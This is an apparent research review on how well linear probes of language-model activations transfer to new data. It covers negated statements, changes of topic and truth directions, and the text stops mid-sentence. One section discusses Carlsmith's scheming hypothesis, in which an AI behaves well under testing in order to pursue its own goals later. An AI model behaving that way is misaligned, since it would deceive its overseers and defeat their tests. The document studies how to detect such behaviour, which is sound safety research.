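# How well linear concept probes transfer in language models, and what that implies for probing goals

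## Linear probes, transfer tests and the question about goals

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. By the time Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers*, it had become a standard way to look for linguistic properties in a network, and critics had pointed out several weaknesses. Safety researchers have since trained probes for truth, harmful requests and deception, and a few have tried to detect a system's goals.

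Most of these uses require a probe to work on data unlike its training data, because the most concerning cases are ones nobody could label beforehand. Transfer is how well a probe performs on such data without retraining.

### Activations and where to read them

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector: an attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

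h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the running total after layer ℓ, known as the residual stream, and h′_ℓ is the total after the attention module has added its output but before the MLP has. Below, an activation is the residual stream vector at one layer and one token. A 40-layer model therefore produces 400 activations for a ten-token sentence, and whoever trains a probe has to choose among them.

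In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose where to read the model's activations by experiment. They used two prompts that differed in one word, with the last statement saying that either Toronto or Chicago is in Canada. They ran the model on the true version and stored its activations. Then they ran it on the false version, swapped in one stored activation at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps changed the answer at the city's name, at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, and at the very end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the activations around the full stop represent whether the whole statement is true, and in a model with 13 billion parameters they read the full stop at layer 15. When they read the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered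 by that word, so that statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

The other way to choose a layer is by trial and error. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors in worked problems, trains a separate probe at every layer and keeps the layer with the best average score.

### Two ways to fit a probe

Every linear probe scores an activation x by a weighted sum of its entries, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and the vector of weights w is the probe direction. Researchers restrict the probe to a weighted sum because, as *The Knowing-Saying Gap* explains, a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy with a complicated boundary that matches no interpretable direction in the network. A linear probe succeeds only if the classes lie on two sides of a flat boundary. There is fair evidence that many concepts can be separated this way, but Barez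 and colleagues also list well-documented exceptions, so a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is missing.

The commoner way of finding w is logistic regression. It turns the score into a probability,

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and adjusts w and the constant b to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. With labels y = 1 for true and y = 0 for false, that loss is

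−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))],

which penalises a confident wrong answer far more than a hesitant one.

The difference-of-means probe needs no such search. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark proposed this method, which they call mass-mean probing, because logistic regression can miss the direction along which a network represents truth. In a toy example, activations have two entries. Truth adds +1 to the first entry and falsehood adds −1, while an unrelated feature, such as sentence length, adds an amount f between −2 and 2 to both. True statements then lie at (1 + f, f) and false ones at (−1 + f, f). If f averages zero in each class, the difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along truth, but scores along it still include f, so a false statement with a large f is classified as true.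 Logistic regression on the same data moves towards the direction (1, −1), where f cancels. Every true statement scores 1 and every false one −1 along that direction, so the classification is perfect even though the direction is no longer that of truth.

That tilt helps only while the other features are arranged as they were in training. Marks and Tegmark therefore add a similar tilt to their probe, by multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix, only when the test data are of the same kind as the training data.

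Neither method shows that the model uses what the probe reads, because a probe can decode information that plays no part in the model's output. Researchers therefore often also try steering, in which they add the probe direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes.

### Scores above and below chance

A common measure of a probe is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 3, 2 and 1, and three false ones 2.5, 0 and −1. The true statement at 3 scores above all three false ones, and those at 2 and 1 each score above two. The probe therefore ranks 7 of the 9 possible true-false pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.78. Reversing the sign of every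 weight reverses the ranking, which leaves only 2 of the 9 pairs correct and an AUROC of 0.22.

Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe above labels five of the six statements correctly. If every score were 10 higher on new data, the probe would label every statement true and accuracy would drop to one half, while the AUROC stayed at 0.78. A fall in accuracy on new data can therefore mean that the direction no longer separates true statements from false ones, or only that the threshold needs to be moved.

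An AUROC of 0.5 means that the probe ranks true statements above false ones no better than guessing. A probe with an AUROC of 0.22 separates the classes as well as one at 0.78, but with the labels reversed. This below-chance transfer is evidence that the probe has picked up something systematic, but in practice it is more dangerous than chance performance. Flipping the sign of the scores would correct the reversal, but noticing it requires labels from the new data, or at least knowledge of which kind of data has arrived, and someone monitoring a deployed model may have neither.

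Marks and Tegmark describe how a reversal can happen. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and its two place names are closely associated. The names are just as closely associated in "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false. Close association therefore goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The probability of the text shifts in much the same way. In their largest model, it correlates with truth at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones.

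For example, a probe might give weight 1 to truth and weight 2 to association, each coded as +1 or −1. Plain true statements then score 3 and plain false ones −3. Negated true statements score 1 − 2 = −1 and negated false ones −1 + 2 = 1, so the probe ranks every negated false statement above every negated true one. With equal weights, every negated statement would score 0 and the AUROC on them would be exactly 0.5, even though truth still contributes fully to the probe direction. A chance-level score can therefore result from two features that cancel.

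The obvious remedy is joint training, or fitting one probe on several kinds of data at once. If the training set has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, association averages out of the difference between the means, which then reflects truth.

### What held-out data cannot settle

Researchers normally test a probe on held-out data, which are examples from the same collection kept out of training. This can detect whether the probe has memorised its training examples, but not which of several correlated features it reads, because the held-out examples contain the same correlations. For example, on plain city statements, a probe for truth alone and a probe for association alone would both score almost perfectly.

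Papers still often infer a particular representation from a high probe score. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which probes for carries and result digits in arithmetic, takes held-out accuracy at or near 100% to show that the model has formed "a clear and stable representation" of the probed quantity. The accuracy shows that the quantity is linearly decodable on those sums, but not whether the probe would still track it in problems built differently. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* is more careful. Its corrupted problems differ from the clean ones in digits, units, magnitude and length as well as in being wrong, so the study also trains probes with one type of error left out and tests them on that type.

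*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that one probe for malicious requests scored 98.8% on data similar to its training data but 7.5% on requests from a different dataset.

Later experiments vary the data in six main ways, and a probe can survive one change and fail another.

| What changes | Example of training data | Example of test data |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | Affirmative statements | The same statements with "not" |
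| Subject matter | Statements about cities | Statements about Spanish vocabulary |
| Wording | One fixed template | Paraphrases of the same content |
| Context | A statement on its own | The statement late in a conversation |
| Concept | True and false statements | Honest and deceptive answers |
| Model | Activations of one network | Activations of another network |

The last two rows describe more demanding tests than the others. A change of concept tests whether two properties that people distinguish share a direction inside the network. A change of model requires a map between the two networks before researchers can apply the probe to the second one, because the networks may not use the same coordinates or even vectors with the same number of dimensions.

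### Why anyone would probe for goals

The interest in goals comes from a limit of behavioural testing. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examined whether an advanced AI might perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later and pursue its own goal, which he calls scheming. A schemer would behave well on the tests designed to expose its motives, so good behaviour would not distinguish it from a well-meaning system. Carlsmith adds that this is hardest to resolve when developers lack other evidence, such as tools for understanding what happens inside the model. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that was somewhat above human level, aware of its own situation and trained by the standard methods of the time. A goal probe, meant to read what a system is pursuing from its activations, would supply some of the missing evidence, provided that there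 is a goal to read.

Whether a model has a distinct internal goal for a probe to find became a matter of dispute through an argument about scheming. One of Carlsmith's arguments is that a very wide range of goals would lead a system to scheme, whereas the harmless goals that also earn high reward in training are fairly specific. Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same style of counting would prove that neural networks never generalise, since far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and succeed elsewhere. They argued that anyone who counts goals but refuses to count behaviours has to assume that goals come first and explain behaviour. They call this assumption goal realism, the view that a goal is a distinct internal thing that guides what the system does. They contrast it with goal reductionism, the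 view that talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, training produces many heuristics that particular contexts activate, and people may find it convenient to summarise them as a goal.

Two of their arguments are directly relevant to probes. The first is that a separate store for goals is inefficient, because a system able to pursue any goal placed in it has to keep information that is useless for its present task and cannot use the shortcuts that specialisation allows. The second is that such a store may not matter much even if it exists. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect that, with enough proposals, the system would choose plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the surgical room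 constantly and never operating, rather than cunning plans to prevent lawsuits. A probe could therefore read the classifier's score without error and still give a poor description of what the planner brings about.

A reductionist could instead reduce a goal to an internal mechanism, much as a physicist reduces heat to the motion of molecules, and the goal would be no less real. Belrose and Pope concede this in a footnote, but reply that an agent's goal cannot change without some change in its behaviour in some possible situation, which suggests to them that behaviour is more basic. This reply looks weak for a neural network. What the network would do in every possible situation depends on its weights, so by the same reasoning the mechanism is more basic still. Their further point is harder to dismiss. What a goal is about may depend partly on the agent's surroundings, which probes do not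 measure.

Carlsmith leaves open whether a system stores its goals separately from the rest of its cognition. He distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, cognition divides into a "goal slot" and an engine of knowledge and planning that works toward whatever goal is in the slot, so changing the goal redirects the whole engine. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, with no sharp line between goals, beliefs and abilities. He treats the difference as a spectrum and places humans somewhere in the middle, since people can plan for unfamiliar tasks but also do things like reach for a cookie without having decided to.

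On Carlsmith's account, training in varied environments favours explicit planning, while training for speed in a narrow range of tasks favours rules of thumb, such as those of a bond trader whose instincts would misfire in another market. Schemers may need explicit planning, because they behave well only when they calculate that doing so serves their goals, and they must be ready to stop when the calculation changes. If so, the systems that most worry Carlsmith would also have the most definite goals for a probe to read.

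The two pictures seem to imply different things about transfer. If a system consults one stored goal in everything it does, a probe that detects the goal in one task should also detect it in quite different tasks. If the system has only heuristics that particular situations activate, a probe trained in one situation would learn that situation's heuristics, and its AUROC should fall towards 0.5 as the test situations become less similar. It could even fall below 0.5 if a heuristic that serves some apparent aim in one setting works against it in another. For systems in the middle of Carlsmith's spectrum, probes should transfer to similar tasks but little further. Transfer doesn't cleanly separate realism from reductionism, though, since a reductionist who identifies goals with internal mechanisms can expect as much of it as a realist does.

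## Truth probes on negated and reversed statements

Researchers discovered the problem with negated statements when they tested a classifier that had looked reliable. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained it to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, whether people or the model had written the statement. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), which later examined the method, describes the design. The classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, rather than a linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on activations from two language models of about 7 billion parameters, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and compared five layers between the 16th and the 32nd (the last). They trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, so that the classifier could not succeed by learning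 the subject matter.

This design guards against only one kind of shortcut. Because the training statements were affirmative on every topic, a probe that tracked a feature accompanying truth across affirmative sentences would have passed the test as easily as one that tracked truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that the classifier failed on statements containing "not". They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that both methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways", and argued on conceptual grounds that such methods would probably not work even if language models have beliefs.

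In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) later tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. He wrote true and false versions of each fact in both affirmative and negated form, then fitted a truth direction to the affirmative statements. On held-out facts, the direction had an AUROC of 0.981 for affirmative statements and 0.079 for negated ones, which means it almost completely reversed the ranking of true and false negated statements.

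### Features that correlate with truth in opposite ways

Marks and Tegmark also generalize their Paris example. They consider two datasets, with a feature f⁺ that correlates with truth in both and a feature f⁻ that correlates with truth in the first but with falsehood in the second. Training a probe on the first dataset alone gives no basis for favoring f⁺ over f⁻.

The same account predicts how true and false statements separate when the activations are plotted along their main directions of variation. If f⁺ varies a lot and f⁻ little, they should separate in the same direction in both datasets. If f⁻ varies much more than f⁺, they should separate in opposite directions. If both vary a lot, the two directions of separation should be roughly at right angles.

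Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false statements in two related datasets can be opposed, at right angles, or aligned in Meta's Llama 2 models. One of their datasets contains comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and another contains comparisons with "smaller". The directions for these two datasets were opposed in the 13-billion-parameter model but aligned in the 70-billion-parameter model. For statements about cities and their negations, the directions in the 13-billion-parameter model were opposed in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. They suggest that the early layers compute something like close association and that a more abstract concept becomes prominent later.

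Marks and Tegmark tested whether these probes detect only how probable a text is. They trained a probe on passages that are neither true nor false, half ending in the most likely next token and half in the 100th most likely. The probe was accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, but worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where the correlation is negative, such as negated vocabulary statements (−0.89). Probability is therefore a plausible example of f⁻, but it cannot explain why some probes work on both kinds of statement.

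Their remedy was to train the probe on statements and their opposites together. Adding negated city statements to the plain ones raised average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probe now handled negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also improved accuracy on datasets built quite differently from either. This second result makes it less likely that the probe had only learned to handle the word "not", and it fits the idea that opposed examples cancel an unwanted feature.

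The steering results are less consistent. Marks and Tegmark steered the model with each probe direction while it judged Spanish vocabulary statements. A score of 0 means steering had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones. For difference-of-means probes in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding negated statements to the city data raised the score from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26, even though the probe trained on both classified the same vocabulary statements better. In the 70-billion-parameter model, adding the "smaller than" statements made almost no difference (0.67 and 0.66). Marks and Tegmark call the result surprising and do not explain it. Training on opposites evidently helps a probe classify statements, but it does not reliably produce a direction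 that the model's answers depend on.

### What the wording alone predicts

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, estimated how much of a transfer score comes from the text and how much from the model by training classifiers that use no language model. These classifiers learn from the same statements as the published probe, but receive only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. Garg calls their score a floor, which a probe has to beat before its score is evidence about the model. The table compares these floors with the accuracy of the difference-of-means probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on Llama 2. Guessing would give 0.50 in every row.

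| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | Probe, 13 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish vocabulary | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

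A classifier that scores 0.00 has learned something about the statements, since guessing would get some of them right. Within the "larger than" dataset, wording alone gives an accuracy of 0.99, because statements that begin with "ninety" are usually true and those that begin with "fifty" are usually false. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the truth value of every statement, so a classifier that has learned to compare the numbers but ignores the word between them will get every "smaller than" statement wrong.

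The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was wrong 93% of the time, almost exactly like a classifier of this sort, so it had probably learned which number is bigger. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model did far better than the floor but hardly better than guessing. This result is compatible with the plot in which the larger model separated both datasets along a common direction, because the shared feature and an f⁻ of about equal strength can cancel in a probe trained only on "larger than".

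The second row has a different problem, because the negated city dataset repeats every city and country from the plain one, with "not" inserted and the label reversed. Garg attributes the floor of 0.35 to a classifier that had memorised some of the pairs and so got them wrong when they were negated. A simpler linear classifier, which had learned almost nothing from the wording, scored 0.47. A probe on activations could fail the same way whenever the test statements are negations of the training statements, and we could then learn nothing from a below-chance score about how the model represents truth. Vicidomini's experiment avoids this problem because the facts tested for the 0.079 result did not appear in training.

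In the last two rows, the jointly trained probes work on different subject matter, where wording alone doesn't help. The contrast with the first two rows is good evidence that the Llama 2 models represent something about truth that both kinds of statement share, and that the probes in the first two rows missed it because their training sets were too narrow.

### The two-dimensional account

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replaced the single truth direction with two. Their model of the activation for statement j in dataset i is

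a_ij = μ_i + τ_ij t_G + τ_ij p_i t_P

Here μ_i is the dataset's mean activation, τ_ij is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p_i is 1 for an affirmative dataset and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, along which true statements score higher than false ones whether they are affirmative or negated. Along t_P, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated.

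The product τp equals 1 whenever the sentence would be true with any "not" removed, so it is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". This is Marks and Tegmark's close association again, so t_P corresponds to their f⁻ and t_G to their f⁺.

The model makes it possible to work out when a probe will fail. In affirmative data, the mean of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones is 2(t_G + t_P). In negated data it is 2(t_G − t_P). Suppose that a share q of the training statements is affirmative and that each polarity has as many true statements as false ones. The dataset means then cancel, and a difference-of-means probe has the direction

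w = 2q(t_G + t_P) + 2(1 − q)(t_G − t_P) = 2[t_G + (2q − 1)t_P]

To see how this probe treats negated statements, take the difference between its average scores for true and false ones. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, their product is zero and the difference comes to

w · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4[|t_G|² − (2q − 1)|t_P|²]

A positive value means the probe ranks negated statements correctly on average, and a negative value means it ranks them in reverse. For affirmative statements, the minus sign becomes a plus.

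Let t_G have length 1 and t_P length 2. Leaving out the common factor of 4, the separation is 5 − 8q for negated statements and 8q − 3 for affirmative ones. With purely affirmative training (q = 1), these are −3 and 5, so the probe ranks affirmative statements very well but negated ones in reverse. At q = 0.75 the negated separation is still −1, and it reaches zero at q = 0.625. The probe ranks both kinds correctly when q is between 0.375 and 0.625, so the training set does not have to be exactly balanced.

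More generally, the probe classifies negated statements correctly when q is below ½(1 + |t_G|²/|t_P|²). If t_G is longer than t_P, this limit is above 1, so even a probe trained only on affirmative statements classifies negated ones correctly. If the two are equally long, that probe's separation on negated statements is exactly zero.

However, the balanced probe separates true and false affirmative statements by a smaller margin. For a probe direction of length 1, the average affirmative statement lies √5 ≈ 2.24 from the midpoint between true and false with the narrow probe (q = 1), but only 1 from it with the balanced probe (q = 0.5). If activations scatter equally in every direction around their averages, the balanced probe will make more mistakes on affirmative statements than the narrow one. A developer who judges probes only by their score on affirmative data would then wrongly choose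 the narrow probe.

The formula also brings Marks and Tegmark's three arrangements under one ratio. The cosine between the affirmative and the negated truth directions, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, is

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)/(|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

It is negative when t_P is longer, zero when the lengths are equal and positive when t_G is longer.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated directions. If the two directions are equally long, t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G, and the training set could be up to about 71% affirmative before the probe reversed negated statements. On the negated statements that the affirmative direction had reversed, the general direction t_G had an AUROC of 0.954.

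Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this model and report 94% accuracy on simple statements. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect a model's trust and cooperation, fitted the same two directions to 354 affirmative and 354 negated statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary. At layer 49, t_G had an AUROC of 1.0 within each group. These scores do not show that a single threshold would work for both groups. The method also subtracts each dataset's mean before fitting, and someone applying the probe to a mixed stream of text may not know which mean to subtract.

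Models may also represent truth in more than two dimensions. Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the training activations and trained a new probe on what remained. Once the training set included statements joined by "and", the probe could again separate true from false compound statements on other topics, so some information about truth lies outside the plane of those two directions. They leave open whether other kinds of sentences would reveal more such information.

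### Whether the fault lies in the model, the probe or the layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute the lesson that Levinstein and Herrmann drew. They argue that the inconsistency lies in weaker language models, and that even simple probes generalise when the model itself represents truth consistently. They trained four kinds of classifier, including a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The number of topics on which the probes succeeded rose with the capability of the model:

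| Model | Topics with successful transfer, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 6 |

For the three smaller models, the chat- and instruction-tuned versions gave the same counts as the base versions. From the chat version of the 13-billion-parameter model onward, the kind of classifier made little difference. The classifiers do not create a truth direction by themselves, because on a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with random weights, the four AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four on the trained model.

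The pattern is suggestive, but "success" here means any AUROC above 0.5, so a probe at 0.55 counts as much as one at 0.99. A bigger problem is that all four classifiers were trained on the same affirmative statements. Their shared failure is good evidence that the form of the classifier isn't the cause, but the training data still could be. On the two-dimensional account, a probe trained only on affirmative statements reverses negations whenever t_P is longer than t_G, even in a model where t_G is usable. Qwen2.5-1.5B seems to be such a model. It is small, and its affirmative direction failed almost completely, yet Vicidomini recovered a general direction from the same layer by using both polarities. Bao and colleagues may therefore have measured how long t_G is relative to t_P in different models, which would be a real difference between them but less than an inability to represent truth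 consistently.

Probes also don't always transfer better in larger models. The probe that Marks and Tegmark trained on plain city statements had an accuracy of 0.75 on negated ones in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only 0.37 in the 70-billion-parameter one. These figures and those of Bao and colleagues come from a single layer in each model, so they could have another explanation.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer on plain statements about cities. Their main model was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers,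 where a probe trained only on affirmative statements ranked negated ones well.

They then measured the share of truth-related variation in the activations that each of Bürger's directions explains. At layer 7, t_P explains about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explains about 0.33, and by the middle layers t_G dominates. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

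These shares roughly fit the derivation, though not exactly, because Poulis and colleagues used logistic regression instead of a difference of means. For balanced data, the variation that truth produces along a direction grows with the square of that direction's length. The ratio of 3.8 at layer 7 is therefore close to the 4 in the worked example, where training only on affirmative statements reversed the probe's verdicts on negated ones. At layer 12 the shares are equal, which puts the probe near the point where its separation is zero. This may explain the mixed result Bao and colleagues got on Llama 3.1 8B. They probed that model at layer 12 or 13, where small differences between topics could decide whether a probe scores above or below 0.5.

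Poulis and colleagues also say that the early layers have not yet computed the truth direction. Their figures don't fully support this, since t_G already explains about a tenth of the variation at layer 7, and joint training might be able to extract it there. Their broader interpretation is still plausible. A model has to work out whether Paris is in France before it can work out whether "Paris is not in France" is true, and the early probes seem to be reading layers between these two steps. They tested only four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the poor result in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 remains unexplained.

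Choosing a layer by its held-out score would not catch the early reversal, because layer 4 scores almost as well as layer 16 on plain city statements. Only testing on negated statements reveals that a layer 4 probe gives reversed answers, so someone has to consider that negation might be a problem before choosing the layer.

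## Truth probes across subject matter and the claim of a universal direction

A probe that handles both affirmative and negated statements may still work only on the subjects in its training data. Marks and Tegmark made the stronger claim that sufficiently large models represent truth in a way that covers statements with different subjects and structures. Their clearest evidence is that probes trained on number comparisons also work on Spanish vocabulary, which wording alone does not explain. In the two larger Llama 2 models, all three of their fitting methods produced probes that were over 95% accurate on this transfer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction along which the city statements vary most also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including more varied ones collected by earlier researchers.

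Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements, so they cannot distinguish truth from related properties such as being commonly believed. They also define truth only for factual statements, which leaves out whether an answer to a question is correct, whether a speaker is being deceptive and whether a text follows an instruction. Most later tests of a universal direction examine one of these omitted cases.

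### Training on many tasks at once

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) describes probes for hallucination, meaning output that the facts or the source text do not support. The probes transferred poorly between tasks, even when trained on two tasks and tested on a third. Each probe may have overfitted to peculiarities of its training tasks, in which case training on many more tasks could isolate a shared signal, or there may be no consistent signal to find.

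In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used many more datasets, 49 in all, covering 17 kinds of task, each with correct and incorrect answers. They trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on eight from the other three, which were answering questions from memory, summarising articles and completing sentences.

Liu and colleagues trained their probe on the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, rather than on a single residual stream activation. They first trained a separate probe on each of the 1,024 heads in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They then took the best few heads for each training dataset and joined their outputs into one vector. Probes on the residual stream were at least 3 percentage points less accurate on unseen tasks.

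The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of probe, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 82% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | 54% | 51% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | The same eight | 69% | 70% |
| All datasets, including the eight | The same eight | 79% | 72% |

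The probes trained only on TruthfulQA lost more than 25 points on new data. The last three rows share their test data, so comparing them gives a fair measure of the recovery. Training on other tasks closed about 60% of the gap for logistic regression and nearly all of it for the difference of means, which had less to gain. The variety of training tasks mattered much more than the number of examples. Accuracy generally rose with the number of tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

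An accuracy of 70% is still modest, since asking the model whether an answer was right gave 65%. In another model, Mistral-7B, the difference-of-means probe reached 77%, compared with 64% for the better of the two methods that used no probe.

The way Liu and colleagues made the false answers could also inflate the scores. When a dataset had none, they usually had GPT-4 Turbo write convincing ones. A probe could then learn to distinguish machine-written answers from the originals, and training on many tasks would not prevent this if most of them had machine-written false answers. This cannot fully explain the scores, because the probes still scored between 60% and 73% on the sentence-completion datasets, which come with their own wrong endings.

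### Probing a model's own mistakes

The evidence against a universal direction comes mainly from probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters freely answer questions from ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews.

Orgad and colleagues first improved the probes by reading them at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, this raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.71 at the last generated token to 0.85, and on mathematics from 0.74 to 0.92. The improved probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On tasks that need other skills, they were no better than uncertainty estimates from the model's output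 probabilities. Given the earlier improvement, weak probes are an unlikely reason for this limited transfer. Orgad and colleagues concluded that language models encode several distinct notions of truth.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in seven datasets, mainly with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions but not to or from biology questions and arithmetic problems. The cosine between two probe directions was usually below 0.5, and pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better (r = 0.59). When a penalty forced most weights to zero, most pairs of probes had less than 15% of their remaining weights in common.

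"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these cosines. A cosine just under 0.5 corresponds to an angle just over 60 degrees, while two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A correlation of 0.59 leaves about 65% of the variation in transfer unexplained.

Azizian and colleagues' attempts to build a probe for an unseen task are better evidence. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh led to large losses in performance. They then allowed labelled examples from the seventh dataset, but only to choose how to weight and add the six existing probe directions. The combined probe was still worse than one trained directly on the seventh dataset. A more flexible classifier, which chose among 16 small neural networks, did no better on unseen tasks than a linear probe.

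They also tried to set a threshold that would let through at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. The default threshold let through 34% on average, but at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method reduced the average to 9%, but recognised only 24% of the correct answers.

Part of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues may come from differences in the kind of error studied. A model may well represent a wrong answer as wrong when researchers supply it, but it often lacks the information to do so when it made the mistake itself. A probe may then have to rely on signs that the model is uncertain or the question is hard, and those signs could easily differ between arithmetic and trivia. This cannot be the whole explanation, because probes also fail to transfer between datasets with supplied answers.

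### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report an extreme failure of this kind. They trained probes on TruthfulQA in eight models and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66. On HaluEval, whose examples combine a question, a passage and an answer, the same probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99 on it, so the information was available, but the absolute cosine similarity between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions was only 0.08.

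Cho and colleagues interpret the low scores to mean that the direction exists but points elsewhere. However, directions at nearly right angles should produce chance performance rather than a reversal. If the activations followed a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, a probe with a cosine of −0.08 to the best one, which scores 0.99, would score about 0.43, far above the lowest score of 0.18.

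Probes can also transfer successfully when their directions have low cosines. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) trained difference-of-means probes to recognise correct answers to multiple-choice questions. In two small models, the directions for school science questions, a biology exam and TruthfulQA had pairwise cosines below 0.15 in absolute value. Selecting answers with the science direction was still 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate on related exam subjects than using the model's own output probabilities, though it failed on TruthfulQA.

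Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer an explanation. The ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal importance, but activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In their data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions effectively mattered. They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

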